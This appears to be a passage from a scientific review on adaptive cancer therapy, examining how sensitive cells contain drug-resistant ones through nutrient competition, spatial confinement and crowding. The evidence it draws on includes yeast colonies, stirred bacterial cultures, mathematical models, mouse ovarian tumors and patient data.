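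Under continuous treatment, the sensitive cells stop growing and the colony's edge stops moving. A resistant clone starts to expand after a delay. In the nine colonies that the researchers followed, the delay was longer for clones farther from the edge. The clone then grows toward the edge and, when it reaches it, spreads outward as a dome. A clone farther in may never escape, because another resistant clone ahead of it has taken over that part of the edge. Resistant cells therefore restrained each other, as they did in the lattice model.

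In 12 other colonies, the researchers ended the treatment after 14 hours, before any clone had escaped. Many advancing clones then stalled and stayed inside the colony. They often stalled before the sensitive cells had fully recovered, so even a partly recovered edge could contain them. But the sensitive cells took many hours to resume growing, and some clones near the edge escaped during this delay.

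Almost no clones escaped when pulses were shorter than 6 hours. A clone keeps advancing after the heat goes off, so the pulse has to end well before the clone reaches the edge. The colonies under continuous treatment would have suggested a longer safe limit, because none of their clones escaped in the first hours of treatment.

These results apply to clones fairly close to the edge. The researchers counted a clone as escaped if it came within 20 µm of the edge and then stayed within 80 µm of it. They left out clones that never came within 500 µm of the edge, so they did not measure how often mutants deep in the center escape.

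### A simulation without physical blocking

Appold and colleagues then built a simulation to test whether competition for nutrients alone could produce this behavior. It divides the dish into a 200 by 200 grid of sites. Each site can hold any number of cells, so cells can't stop each other from dividing by taking up space. Once a site passes a certain density, growing cells spread into the neighboring sites, and the colony expands.

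Resistant cells grow at rate *αN*, where *N* is the local amount of nutrient and *α* is a constant. Sensitive cells grow at *αξN*, where *ξ* is the fraction of normal growth that the treatment allows. It is 1 without treatment and 0 when the treatment has stopped them completely. The nutrient changes according to

∂*N*/∂*t* = *D*∇²*N* − *βα*(*ξS* + *R*)*N*,

where *S* and *R* are the local densities of sensitive and resistant cells. The first term describes diffusion, with fresh nutrient entering from the borders of the grid. The second describes consumption, which is proportional to growth, with *β* as the amount of nutrient that a unit of growth uses up. A cell that has stopped growing therefore consumes nothing.

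A simplified version shows why this confines a clone. Imagine a wide layer of sensitive cells at an even density *S*, with nutrient entering from one side and too few resistant cells to matter. When diffusion and consumption balance, the nutrient falls to 37 percent of its level (a factor of 1/e) over each distance

ℓ = √(*D*/(*βαξS*)).

A resistant clone at a depth of 3ℓ grows at e⁻³, or 5 percent, of the rate it would have at the edge. If treatment cuts the growth of the sensitive cells to a quarter, ℓ doubles. The clone is then at a depth of 1.5 times the new ℓ and grows at 22 percent of the edge rate, more than four times as fast as before. If the sensitive cells stop growing completely, only the resistant cells use up the nutrient.

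The colony's expansion also helps suppress resistant clones. As the edge advances toward fresh nutrient, a clone that stays in place ends up deeper below the edge. Treatment stops the expansion and lets more nutrient into the colony. When treatment pauses, the sensitive cells at the edge resume consuming nutrient, and the edge moves away from the clone.

The simulated clones behaved much like the real ones. They advanced during treatment, and a pause could confine them again if it came early enough. But the match under continuous treatment is weak evidence, because the researchers had set the nutrient's diffusion and consumption partly to reproduce how long clones at different depths took to start growing. The renewed confinement is a better test, because the researchers did not fit the model to what happened to individual clones after a pulse. They set the timing of the treatment's effect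 using the growth of whole colonies during pulses and pauses.

### Sensitive cells that must grow to be useful

The simulation shows that resource depletion can confine a clone without any rule of physical blocking. Crowding may still play a part in a real colony, where growing cells push one another outward, but the living colonies also provide evidence against simple physical blocking. In the lattice model, a resistant cell enclosed by cells that neither die nor move could never divide. Heated yeast cells stay in place and do not die, yet resistant clones grew out past them.

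The yeast model and the simulated spheroids of Bacevic and colleagues could both be right about their own conditions, although competition for oxygen failed to contain resistant cells in the spheroids once crowding no longer blocked division. The spheroids received a constant dose that almost halted the sensitive cells, and confinement by nutrients also fails in the yeast model when treatment never stops.

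How well the yeast result applies to tumors depends partly on how much a cell consumes after it stops dividing. A tumor cell that a drug has stopped from dividing may still use oxygen to stay alive, so it could keep starving a resistant nest during treatment, unlike a stopped cell in the yeast model. A drug that also lowers the cell's metabolism would act more like the heat.

### Evidence that the interior is starved

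Appold and colleagues did not measure nutrients inside their colonies, a measurement they describe as experimentally challenging. Independent evidence that food shifts inward comes from bacteria. In *Nutrient Gradients Mediate Complex Colony-Level Antibiotic Responses in Structured Microbial Populations*, Stevanovic, Boukéké-Lesplulier and colleagues (2022) grew *E. coli* in chambers 170 µm deep and less than 2 µm high, with fresh medium flowing past one end. Cells near the opening grew quickly while cells at the back were dormant, and the transition spanned only about 25 µm.

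The researchers then added the antibiotic tetracycline to the medium. Growth near the opening dropped, and some dormant cells deeper in the chamber started growing again. All the cells carried the same resistance genes, which let them pump the drug out. As cells near the opening switched on these genes and recovered, the deeper cells became dormant again. After about five hours, growth near the opening settled at 75 percent of its original rate, and the boundary between growing and dormant cells lay 20 µm deeper than before. The original pattern returned within three hours after the drug was gone.

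A dye with molecules about the size of tetracycline spread through the chamber quickly, so poor drug penetration probably doesn't explain why the deeper cells grew. Besides the extra food, these cells had the advantage that slow-growing cells already contained more of the pump that removes the drug. The bacteria were all of one kind, so the experiment shows growth moving inward but not competition between sensitive and resistant cells.

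Stevanovic and colleagues did not measure nutrients either, and they point out another explanation that would produce the same result. Growing cells might release a waste product that builds up in the interior and stops growth there. If the edge grew more slowly, it would produce less waste, and the inner cells would revive just as they would with more food. Mechanical pressure might also ease when the edge stops growing. Growing yeast colonies on richer and poorer agar would help separate these explanations.

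### Three pulse lengths

Short pulses keep the resistant clones inside the colony, but they also let sensitive cells enlarge it. To find the best compromise, Appold and colleagues simulated many combinations of pulse and pause, with 20 runs of each. The time to progression was longest along a narrow ridge of combinations. Pulses shorter than those on the ridge led to early progression because of sensitive cells, and longer ones did so because resistant cells had escaped. The resistant share rose sharply near the ridge.

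They then tested three pulse lengths in living colonies, each followed by 18 hours without treatment. A colony had progressed when its area reached 71 mm², the size of the largest round colony that fitted in the camera's view. Pulses of 6.5 hours worked best:

| Schedule | Colonies | Share of time under treatment | Median time gained by 6.5-hour pulses over this schedule (95 percent confidence interval) |
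|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours on, 18 off | 10 | 18 percent | 24.5 hours (17 to 38.25) |
| 6.5 hours on, 18 off | 25 | 27 percent | – |
| 9 hours on, 18 off | 10 | 33 percent | 21 hours (3 to 35.5) |
| Continuous | 9 | 100 percent | 25.5 hours (16 to 40.5) |

The median times to progression under 4-hour pulses and continuous treatment differed by only about an hour, but the colonies progressed for opposite reasons. With 4-hour pulses, sensitive cells grew back in every pause while resistant clones stayed confined. Under continuous treatment, sensitive cells did not grow, but resistant clones reached the edge one after another. One could not tell from colony size alone whether a colony had received too little treatment or too much.

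The advantage over 9-hour pulses is the least certain, because its confidence interval goes down to 3 hours. The difference in resistance supports it, though, since resistant cells increased only slightly with 6.5-hour pulses, while many more clones escaped with 9-hour pulses. In these colonies, pulses that were too short and pulses that were too long differed by 5 hours. In idw's *The Right Timing of Treatment Keeps Resistant Cells in Check* (2026), a press release on the study, Citak says that even small changes in timing can determine whether therapy succeeds.

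The experiment covers a very small part of the simulated range. With only three pulse lengths, it can't show how sharp the boundary is, and resistance seemed to rise more gradually than in the simulation. In other experiments that varied the pause, its length seemed to matter less than the model predicted. The experiment is also not an entirely independent test of the model, because the researchers took some of the model's delays from colonies treated for 7 hours and left alone for 18, which is almost the schedule that worked best.

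### Growth that does not recover in time

Nine-hour pulses failed gradually, with the sensitive cells at the edge growing a little more slowly after each cycle. The delays in the model help explain this. Heat takes about 12 hours to stop the sensitive cells from growing, and its effect builds steadily over that time. If the heat goes off sooner, the effect still increases for another 1.5 hours. Growth starts to recover 11 hours after the pulse ends, and full recovery from a complete stop takes about another 12 hours.

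An 18-hour pause therefore contains only 7 hours of recovery. If growth always recovers at the same speed, those 7 hours restore about 57 percentage points of the normal rate. A 4-hour pulse lowers growth to about 55 percent of normal, so the cells return to full growth before the next pulse. A 6.5-hour pulse lowers growth to 35 percent, and the pause brings it back to 93 percent.

A 9-hour pulse lowers growth to 15 percent, and growth has recovered to only 72 percent when the second pulse begins. The second pulse stops growth completely. Growth then recovers to just 57 percent in the next pause, and each later pulse starts at about that level. The formula for ℓ suggests that, at the lowest point of the first cycle, nutrients could reach further toward the clones inside, to 1.3 times their usual depth with the 4-hour pulse, 1.7 times with the 6.5-hour pulse and 2.6 times with the 9-hour pulse.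 These are upper limits, because nutrients need time to diffuse inward. From the second cycle on, the 9-hour schedule repeatedly leaves the sensitive cells consuming almost nothing.

In the full simulation, the nutrients then do not return to their earlier position during the pause. Each new pulse begins with nutrients reaching deeper into the colony, and the clones start from wherever the last pulse left them. A pulse that would be safe once can therefore be too long when repeated.

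By the same rough calculation, growth recovers fully only if the pulse is at least 12.5 hours shorter than the pause. With an 18-hour pause, the pulse can last at most 5.5 hours. Each extra hour of pause allows about one more hour of treatment. Consistent with this, the ridge in the simulations rose in a straight line for pauses of medium length. For long pauses, the time a clone needs to escape during a single pulse sets the limit, rather than recovery.

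The 6.5-hour pulse slightly exceeds this estimate, so a small deficit should build up over the cycles. In the living colonies, the average growth of sensitive cells per cycle stayed almost constant, which suggests that the loss was too slow to matter within a week, though it might over a longer period. When Appold and colleagues ran their simulations past the point of progression, the boundary moved toward shorter pulses before it settled, so the best schedule depends partly on how long treatment lasts.

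### Waiting for growth to return

Sensitive cells recover at different speeds, so a fixed schedule can be too long for some colonies. In a further test with eight colonies, Appold and colleagues adjusted the treatment to the colonies' growth. They kept the heat on until the colonies seemed to stop expanding, then waited for growth to return to its earlier rate before treating again. This led to three treatment periods. They could not use the rule from the prostate cancer trial, because a colony whose cells don't die never shrinks to half its size.

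The colonies grew more slowly under this form of adaptive therapy than under any fixed schedule, and most had not progressed by the end of the experiment. Waiting for growth to return avoids the gradual loss that occurred with 9-hour pulses. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the recording stopped early, at 126 hours, and the researchers estimated the growth between then and a single picture taken 16 hours later.

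Resistant populations also varied more than under any fixed schedule, possibly because the treatment lasted until growth had stopped. Given the delays in the model, this takes about 12 hours, twice the pulse length that almost eliminated escapes. Some colonies may have had a clone close enough to the edge to escape in that time, while others did not. Ending each pulse earlier but still waiting for full recovery might reduce the variation. Appold and colleagues call their version a proof of principle and suggest that the return of growth could help guide treatment in patients, alongside tumor size.

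### Cell death and uneven treatment

The heat only pauses growth, while many cancer drugs kill cells. When Appold and colleagues added killing to their simulation, the boundary between control and escape remained, but it moved toward shorter pulses as the killing increased. They expected this because a colony that has lost sensitive cells needs longer to rebuild a confining edge. All the sensitive cells in the yeast experiment survived the 6.5-hour heat pulse, so a pulse of that length would probably be too long for a drug that kills at a similar pace.

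They also simulated a treatment that was strongest at the edge and weaker farther in, as when a drug penetrates a tumor poorly. One pulse length still worked best, and resistant clones were easier to confine when the treatment weakened more steeply with depth, probably because sensitive cells just behind the edge kept growing and used up nutrients that would otherwise have reached the clones deeper inside.

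Neither simulation includes immune cells, blood vessels or crawling cells, and both the colonies and the simulations were essentially flat. idw reports that the researchers do not consider the findings ready for use in patients. They suggest looking for the effect in tumors with few blood vessels, whose starved interiors most resemble the inside of a colony. They add that drugs that block vessel growth might strengthen confinement, and that trials of intermittent treatment might have failed partly because their schedules missed the narrow range that works. However, fewer vessels may also deliver less drug, and in the compartment model of Fu and colleagues, new resistance arises most easily where the drug is weak.

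## Containment without spatial structure

In *Antibiotics can be used to contain drug-resistant bacteria*, Hansen, Karslake and colleagues (2020) found that sensitive bacteria held back resistant ones for many hours in a stirred liquid, where no cell keeps the same neighbors, but only when the bacteria were dense enough. This suggests that sensitive cells can contain resistant ones without surrounding them or lying between them and their food.

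### Bacteria in a stirred vial

Hansen and colleagues used *E. coli* and doxycycline, an antibiotic that stops bacteria from making proteins. They made the resistant strain by growing the strain REL606 in rising doses of the drug for three days. The sensitive strain, REL607, differs from REL606 by a single mutation that changes the color of its colonies but not its growth. Doxycycline halves the resistant strain's growth at 210 nanograms per milliliter and the sensitive strain's at 49. Without the drug, the resistant strain grows about 10 percent more slowly than the sensitive strain.

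The bacteria lived in 17 mL vials with magnetic stirrers. Pumps constantly added fresh medium and removed the same volume of liquid, including the cells in it. The researchers tracked the number of bacteria by optical density (OD), a measure of how cloudy the liquid is. With no drug and no pumping, the population levels off at an OD of 0.3 to 0.4.

Each experiment compared three vials. The mixed vial started at an OD of 0.2, with nine sensitive cells for every resistant one. The second vial had the same number of resistant cells but no sensitive ones, and the third had only the sensitive cells. Whenever the mixed vial's OD rose above 0.2, a computer added doxycycline, up to 125 ng/mL, and gave the other two vials the same doses, so a difference in drug concentration couldn't explain why resistant cells grew faster in one vial than in another. The researchers then repeated the experiment with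 a threshold of 0.1, using the same number of resistant cells and fewer sensitive ones.

The escape time is the time until a vial exceeded its threshold by 0.025, a margin that allows for measurement noise. At the higher threshold, resistant cells alone escaped in 6 to 9 hours, while all but one of the mixed vials stayed contained until the experiment ended, after more than 18 hours. At the lower threshold, resistant cells alone escaped in 5 to 8 hours, and the mixed vials took about as long. At both thresholds, sensitive cells alone slowly declined.

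In further runs with thresholds from 20 to 50 percent of the carrying capacity, a higher threshold greatly lengthened the escape time of the mixed vials but not that of the resistant cells alone. Containment delayed the resistant cells but did not eliminate them. The mixed vials the researchers checked at the end of the main experiment contained mostly resistant cells.

### Competition through a shared liquid

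In a stirred vial, all the cells feed from the same liquid, so each sensitive cell leaves slightly less for every resistant one. Hansen and colleagues did not identify what ran short, and their model slows all growth in proportion to how full of cells the vial is. The strength of the competition surprised them, because the pumps kept renewing the medium and undisturbed bacteria still grow exponentially at these densities.

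The outflow helps explain this because it removes about 0.4 percent of the cells every minute, however slowly they are dividing, and so acts like turnover. The model's fitted values, with a carrying capacity of 0.35, can be used to estimate the effect roughly. At the highest drug dose, resistant cells alone at an OD of 0.02 double about every 1.6 hours. They would take 2.5 hours in a vial held at an OD of 0.1 and 10 hours in one held at 0.2. Crowding at 0.2 only about halves their division rate, but the outflow then removes most of the new cells.

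The same values suggest that the drug also contributed. At 125 ng/mL, doxycycline slows even the resistant strain by about a fifth. Together with crowding and outflow, this would stop a purely resistant population from growing once it reached an OD between 0.20 and 0.27, a range that includes the escape limit of 0.225. The drug schedule was also set for the mixed vial, not for the vial with only resistant cells. The experiment shows that sensitive cells slowed resistant ones without enclosing them, but the length of the delay depended partly on the drug.

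A stirred vial has even less spatial structure than a flat dish, so lack of depth alone less convincingly explains why R50 cells were not contained on dishes.

### The equations for a well-mixed tumor

Strobl and colleagues describe a well-mixed tumor with two equations, which Browning, Crossley and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive therapy under parametric, structural, and measurement uncertainty*, write as

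d*S*/d*t* = *r*ₛ*S*(1 − (*S* + *R*)/*K*)(1 − *γ*) − *dS*

d*R*/d*t* = *r*ᵣ*R*(1 − (*S* + *R*)/*K*) − *dR*.

*S* and *R* are the numbers of sensitive and resistant cells, *r*ₛ and *r*ᵣ are their division rates with unlimited room, *K* is the carrying capacity, and *d* is the death rate. The drug's effect, *γ*, is zero during a pause. Strobl and colleagues set it to 1.5 at full dose, which matches the kill rate in their lattice model.

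The second equation includes neither the drug nor any cell's position. Sensitive cells affect resistant ones only by adding to the total, *S* + *R*. Growth falls linearly as the population fills its carrying capacity, a form of competition called *logistic growth*.

With the division rate for prostate cancer, 0.027 per day, and no fitness cost, resistant cells grow as follows:

| Share of carrying capacity filled | Net growth without turnover | Net growth with 30 percent turnover |
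|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.35 percent a day (doubles in 51 days) | 0.54 percent a day (doubles in 128 days) |
| 65 percent | 0.95 percent a day (doubles in 73 days) | 0.14 percent a day (doubles in 513 days) |
| 90 percent | 0.27 percent a day (doubles in 257 days) | −0.54 percent a day (halves in 128 days) |

When a tumor goes from 50 to 90 percent full, the resistant cells' net growth falls by 80 percent without turnover. With turnover, the cells go from growing to declining at the same rate. However, a well-mixed tumor with that turnover cannot stay more than 70 percent full. It could stay 65 percent full, and a rise from 50 to 65 percent reduces the resistant cells' net growth by 30 percent without turnover and by 75 percent with it.

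### A benefit without a fitness cost

The results in the table do not depend on resistant cells growing more slowly than sensitive ones. Continuous therapy clears cells from the tumor, which moves the resistant cells toward the top of the table, and each pause in adaptive therapy moves them back down.

While resistant cells are rare, their growth depends on the average number of sensitive cells. Buhler, Terry and colleagues (2021), in *Do mechanisms matter?*, derive a formula for this. If no cells die naturally and all compete equally, the resistant population grows from *R*₀ to *R*₁ in a time

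ln(*R*₁/*R*₀) / (*r*ᵣ(1 − *S̄*/*K*)),

where *S̄* is the average number of sensitive cells over that time. At a division rate of 0.027 per day, a hundredfold increase takes 171 days with no sensitive cells, 341 days if they fill half the carrying capacity on average, and 682 days if they fill three quarters. Buhler and colleagues list a cost of resistance among the assumptions behind adaptive therapy, but their formula gives a delay without one.

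The simulations of Strobl and colleagues are consistent with this. Without a fitness cost or turnover, adaptive therapy gained between 3 and 104 days when 1 percent of cells were resistant, and between 19 and 211 days when 0.1 percent were. The gain was larger in fuller tumors. When 10 percent of cells were resistant, treatment never paused and there was no gain.

### What Viossat and Noble prove

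Viossat and Noble (2021), in *A theoretical analysis of tumour containment*, prove that containment works best in a broad class of models without positions. They assume that:

1. Sensitive cells grow without treatment, higher doses slow them, and no treatment leaves more of them than giving no drug.
2. The drug does not affect resistant cells.
3. Adding sensitive cells never makes resistant cells grow faster.
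4. Mutations after treatment begins are rare enough to ignore.

They do not assume a fitness cost. Resistant cells may even grow faster than sensitive ones.

Under *ideal containment*, the drug keeps the tumor at exactly its starting size for as long as any sensitive cells remain. By the theorem, no other treatment can keep the tumor at or below that size for longer. Eliminating all the sensitive cells immediately is the worst of the treatments that eliminate them before the tumor exceeds that size.

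The proof divides the growth of the resistant population into small steps. By the third assumption, each step takes longest when there are as many sensitive cells as possible. If the tumor may not exceed size *N*₀ and has *R* resistant cells, it has room for at most *N*₀ − *R* sensitive ones. Ideal containment keeps exactly that many, so every step takes at least as long as under any other treatment. Ideal containment fails only when resistant cells alone fill the tumor, and any other treatment would have failed by then.

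Ideal containment would need a drug that can remove sensitive cells at any speed. In Viossat and Noble's main example, containment with a limited dose did almost as well. It kept the tumor within its starting size for 318 days, compared with 340 under ideal containment, 236 under continuous therapy and 186 after immediate elimination of the sensitive cells.

When a drug kills only dividing cells, extra resistant cells protect some sensitive cells from it by crowding the tumor and stopping them from dividing. Some earlier proofs had ruled this out. In *Tumor containment for Norton-Simon models*, Alvarez and Viossat (2022) recover the results by comparing tumors when they have the same number of resistant cells, instead of at the same time.

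None of this establishes how much sensitive cells slow the growth of resistant ones in a real tumor. The third assumption holds even if sensitive cells have no effect, in which case ideal containment lasts no longer than immediate elimination.

### Tumors far below their carrying capacity

The tumor in Viossat and Noble's example has 10 billion cells, 230,000 of them resistant, and a carrying capacity of 2 trillion, so it is only 0.5 percent full. Under logistic growth, sensitive cells would hardly slow the resistant ones. Let *n* be the share of the carrying capacity filled at the start and *L* the natural logarithm of the total number of cells divided by the number of resistant ones. Without deaths or a fitness cost, ideal containment lasts *L*/(*r*(1 − *n*)), while eliminating the sensitive cells immediately keeps the tumor at or below its starting size for about (*L* − ln(1 − *n*))/*r*.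 For this tumor, containment lasts less than half a percent longer than elimination. If the tumor were 75 percent full, with the same proportion of resistant cells, containment would last three and a half times as long as elimination.

Viossat and Noble find a large benefit at 0.5 percent because they use *Gompertzian growth*, in which each cell's growth rate is proportional to ln(*K*/*N*), where *N* is the total number of cells. Every tenfold increase in size lowers the growth rate by the same amount, so a tumor slows long before *N* is close to *K*. For the same tumor, ideal containment lasts 83 percent longer than immediate elimination.

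Enclosure may be part of the reason that large tumors grow this way, so this benefit does not show that enclosure is unnecessary. Alvarez and Viossat give growth at the boundary as one explanation for why a smaller share of the cells divides in a larger tumor. They also consider a model in which the growth rate per cell is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of cells, as it is in a ball of cells that grows only at its rim. An equation that does not track cells' positions can therefore still include the average effect of position. The stirred bacteria are better evidence on whether enclosure is necessary, because no cell in the vial was enclosed.

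Sensitive cells can also do harm at low numbers if cells grow better when more of them are present, which ecologists call an *Allee effect*. In Buhler and colleagues' model of this effect, some adaptive schedules performed poorly because they never reduced the population below the size at which growth falters.

### When sensitive cells supply resistant ones

Sensitive cells can also mutate into resistant ones. Suppose that a fraction *μ* of sensitive cells' divisions produces a resistant cell. Under logistic growth, with both types dividing at rate *r*, sensitive cells then add *μrS*(1 − *N*/*K*) resistant cells per day. By crowding, they prevent *rRS*/*K* births among the resistant cells already present. They add more than they prevent when

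*R* < *μ*(*K* − *N*).

*How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent*, an earlier theoretical paper led by Hansen, calls this point the *balance threshold* and gives a version that includes fitness costs. Below the threshold, keeping sensitive cells speeds up resistance.

If one division in a million produces a resistant cell, the threshold for the tumor of 10 billion cells is about 2 million resistant cells. The tumor has only 230,000, so the sensitive cells would at first do more harm than good. If its carrying capacity were 12.5 billion, the tumor would be 80 percent full and the threshold would be only 2,500. By the same calculation, the threshold in the bacterial experiment was at most a few thousand cells, even at this mutation rate, and each mixed vial started with about 270 million resistant cells. Hansen and colleagues therefore left mutation out of their model, and they never observed sensitive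 cells speeding up resistance.

The harm may be small. The 230,000 resistant cells would pass the threshold after about three doublings and fill the tumor after another 12. Alvarez and Viossat cite an earlier analysis suggesting that mutation could make the maximum dose only slightly better than containment. The case for killing sensitive cells is much stronger when there are no resistant cells at the start, because a cure may then be possible and any surviving sensitive cell could produce resistant ones.

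Alvarez and Viossat also work out when an additional sensitive cell would slow resistance under different growth laws. Their condition does not depend on the mutation rate, because a higher rate also means more resistant cells have built up before treatment. Without a fitness cost, any detectable tumor meets the condition under Gompertzian growth. Under logistic growth, a tumor of 10 billion cells meets it only if it is at least about 4 percent of its carrying capacity.

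A fitness cost can make containment less certain. The cost keeps resistant cells rarer before treatment, so new mutants account for a larger share of the growth in resistance. In the Gompertzian example, the condition fails if resistant cells grow at less than 81 percent of the sensitive cells' rate. Containment might still work better in such a tumor, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

A large surviving population carries other risks. Browning and colleagues assume that the risk of metastasis rises with a tumor's surface area, so a tumor with eight times as many cells has four times the risk. With this risk included, adaptive therapy could be worse than continuous therapy, even though it delayed progression.

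### What position adds to density

Sensitive cells can thus slow resistant ones without enclosing them, as long as the whole population is close enough to a shared limit. Enclosure can do the same even in a tumor that could still grow hundreds of times larger. Strobl and colleagues describe trapped cells as close to their local carrying capacity, and suggest that this could make a fitness cost unnecessary in small tumors.

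Enclosure can also stop growth completely, which is difficult in a well-mixed population. In the logistic model without turnover, resistant cells keep growing, however slowly, until the population reaches carrying capacity. In Viossat and Noble's Gompertzian model, with their usual carrying capacity and largest tolerable tumor size, containing a tumor forever would require a sensitive cell to suppress resistant cells almost 29 times as strongly as a resistant cell does. A complete ring of sensitive cells around a resistant nest can stop its growth without this difference.

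Sensitive cells restrain only the resistant nests they surround, so a single resistant nest at the open edge can expand while the others stay contained. Two tumors with the same numbers of sensitive and resistant cells can therefore respond very differently to adaptive therapy, and a well-mixed model cannot predict this difference.

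## Evidence from mice and patients

Longer control of a tumor does not show why a treatment worked. Evidence for competition must also show that resistant cells grow more slowly when sensitive cells are present, and evidence for confinement must show that this slowdown depends on where the sensitive cells are. Mouse experiments provide some evidence of competition, and a small prostate cancer trial suggests longer control. The evidence for confinement in living tumors is weaker and consists mostly of separate observations of where cells are and where they divide.

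### Ovarian tumors in mice

*Adaptive Therapy Exploits Fitness Deficits in Chemotherapy-Resistant Ovarian Cancer* (2025) compares two human cell lines. OVCAR4 is sensitive to platinum drugs. The researchers made the resistant line, Ov4Cis, by growing OVCAR4 in one of these drugs, cisplatin, for 16 weeks.

In rich medium, the resistant line Ov4Cis outgrew the sensitive line OVCAR4. The ratio between them changed at the same rate whatever the starting mixture, so neither line seemed to affect the other. The researchers then cut the serum to a twentieth and let the cells fill the dish. Under these conditions, the sensitive cells grew faster, by 0.08 doublings a day, and the resistant cells grew more slowly alongside them than alone. More resistant cells also died when the share of sensitive cells was higher.

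This is direct evidence of competition on a flat surface. R50 cells had escaped competition on flat dishes, but those dishes were never full. The researchers changed crowding and nutrient supply at the same time, so it is unclear which mattered more. Medium from sensitive cells slowed resistant cells no more than medium from other resistant cells did, so the sensitive cells probably don't release a harmful substance. Nutrient shortage is still a possible cause, since both lines use up the medium. In one of three other pairs of lines, the rarer line always did worse, whether it was sensitive or resistant.

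The resistant share fell over 12 weeks in the untreated mouse tumors, which grew from mixtures of OVCAR4 and Ov4Cis that were 10, 50 or 80 percent sensitive. The fall alone does not prove competition, because even if the two lines had grown independently, the same difference in growth rate of 0.08 doublings a day would have shifted their ratio about a hundredfold in that time and made an even mixture 99 percent sensitive.

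Stained sections of five nodules, from tumors that began as even mixtures, show where the resistant cells were. They formed small islands inside sensitive tissue, and only 1 of 11 islands lay at the edge of a nodule. Whether that is fewer than expected by chance depends on how wide the edge is taken to be. In a round section, the outer 5 percent of the radius covers about 10 percent of the area, so random placement would put about one island there. It would put about four in the outer 20 percent, which covers 36 percent of the area.

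Some of the islands might not have been resistant, either. The researchers identified resistant cells by the absence of the green label that marked sensitive ones, but cells can lose this label, as did a line they had derived from labeled OVCAR4 cells in treated mice. They also did not compare how fast islands grew in different surroundings, which a test of confinement would require.

### Adaptive dosing with and without a mixture

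The treatment experiment used carboplatin and another resistant line, Ov4Carbo, so the results from the 12-week mixtures do not describe the treated tumors. Mice on the standard schedule received three doses, four days apart. Mice on the adaptive schedule started with the same dose and then received weekly doses adjusted to the size of one tumor. When tumors began with 80 percent sensitive cells, median survival was 11.25 weeks on the standard schedule. Too few mice on the adaptive schedule died during the experiment to calculate a median. Each standard group had only two mice, and the difference was just short of statistical significance (*P* = 0.06).

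The unmixed tumors are more informative about the mechanism. Adaptive dosing also prolonged survival in mice with tumors made only from sensitive cells. Four of these five mice survived for 20 weeks without tumor growth, and the fifth lost weight for unknown reasons but had no tumor when it died. Adaptive dosing prolonged survival even in mice with tumors made only from resistant cells, although all of those tumors progressed within eight weeks.

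OVCAR4 may have contained a few resistant cells from the start, because the researchers had earlier traced their resistant lines to a clone already present in the parent population. But the resistant tumors had few if any sensitive cells to preserve, so competition between the two types is unlikely to explain their slower progression.

A simpler explanation is that every mouse on the adaptive schedule received more carboplatin in total, because the standard course ended after three doses while adaptive dosing continued. The researchers acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of competition from that of the extra drug. They argue for competition partly because the average daily dose was no higher under adaptive dosing. They also cite breast cancer experiments in mice in which repeated standard treatment led to worse survival than adaptive treatment.

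One result resembled competitive release. Mice with resistant tumors survived a median of 5.75 weeks on the standard schedule and 15.25 weeks without any drug. The researchers suggest that carboplatin had killed the last sensitive cells in these tumors. However, each group had only two mice, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Nests inferred from a blood marker

Strobl and colleagues also looked for signs of spatial structure in their fit to the records of 65 men with prostate cancer. The men took hormone treatment until their level of PSA, a blood protein that doctors use to track the amount of cancer, returned to normal. They started again when it passed an upper limit. The lattice model fit the records of men who went through these cycles quickly when it had many small resistant nests, and those of men who went through them slowly when it had a few large ones.

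Nobody observed these nests directly, because PSA gives a single number for all the cancer in the body, so their arrangement came from the model's rules. The researchers scattered the cells at random at the start of each simulation and found that differences in fitness cost and turnover explained most of the variation between men. Most nests survive but stay small when the fitness cost is high and few cells die, while most disappear and the survivors grow large when the fitness cost is low and many cells die.

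The well-mixed model, which fitted these records slightly better, also linked fast cycling to high cost and low turnover. For 45 of the 65 men, the two models differed by less than 10 percentage points in the share of PSA variation they explained. The records are therefore not evidence that the tumors contained nests.

Some of the fitted values are also hard to believe. The average fitness cost was 78 percent, meaning resistant cells would divide at about a fifth of the rate of sensitive ones. For eight men, the full version of the lattice model did not reproduce the cycles at all. Strobl and colleagues advise taking the result "with a grain of salt". They do mention one independent clue, which is that the original trial reported a possible trend toward longer early pauses in men with low Gleason scores. Low scores indicate more orderly glands, so the trend would fit compact nests in slow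 cyclers.

### Faster division at the edge

Confinement is more plausible in tumors whose inner cells divide less than those at the edge. Lewinsohn, Bedford and colleagues (2023), in *State-dependent evolutionary models reveal modes of solid tumour growth*, estimated this difference from DNA. Cells acquire mutations as they divide, so a lineage that spent most of its history at a fast-growing edge carries more mutations than one trapped inside. The edge lineage also branches more often in the tumor's cell family tree. Their method uses both mutations and branching to estimate how fast cells divided at the edge and inside.

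In one patient's liver tumor, cells at the edge divided an estimated 6.4 times as fast as those in the center (95 percent credible interval 4.5 to 8.3), based on DNA from 16 small samples. In a second liver tumor from the same patient, the estimate was 2.8 times as fast (2.4 to 3.3), based on 9 samples.

The interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate for the first tumor. When Lewinsohn and colleagues defined the edge more widely, as a tenth of the tumor's diameter, the evidence for faster division there became weaker and more variable. An analysis that ignored the link between division and mutation found slightly faster division in the center of the tumors, though simulations suggested that this analysis needed far more samples to be reliable.

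Other cancers may grow differently. According to *Spatial structure governs the mode of tumour evolution*, researchers have proposed edge-growth models for certain liver cancers, but liver cancers in general grow in many different ways. Lewinsohn and colleagues cite a study in which many colorectal tumors lacked the genetic signs of edge growth. They also cite work on kidney cancer that found the closest relatives of metastases in the tumor's interior.

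The liver samples don't show which cells were resistant. Lack of oxygen, or crowding by a cell's own relatives, could also explain why cells in the center divided slowly. But if the estimates are right, a clone's position in these tumors affected its growth far more than a 5 or 10 percent reduction in fitness would.

### Maps of treated tumors

Comparing maps of a tumor's clones before and after treatment could show whether resistant clones expand where sensitive cells have died. *Early evolutionary branching across spatial domains predisposes to clonal replacement under chemotherapy* (2024) traced genetically distinct subclones in 12 patients with neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer of nerve tissue. Before chemotherapy, the subclones formed a dense patchwork, with the centers of their territories typically 1.7 mm apart. In primary tumors after chemotherapy, the centers were typically 6.5 mm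 apart, and there were one-fifteenth as many subclones per square millimeter.

Competitive release would produce this pattern if a few survivors spread into the space left by other subclones. But the spacing would also increase if the drug killed most subclones and the survivors stayed where they were. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether each surviving territory had grown.

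Doe, Ors and colleagues (2026) produced more detailed maps in *Serial Spatial Transcriptomics Reveal Divergent Routes to Therapy Resistance*. They recorded the activity of 960 genes in 345,207 cells from ten biopsies of four patients with metastatic breast cancer. The biopsies covered up to three and a half years of treatment.

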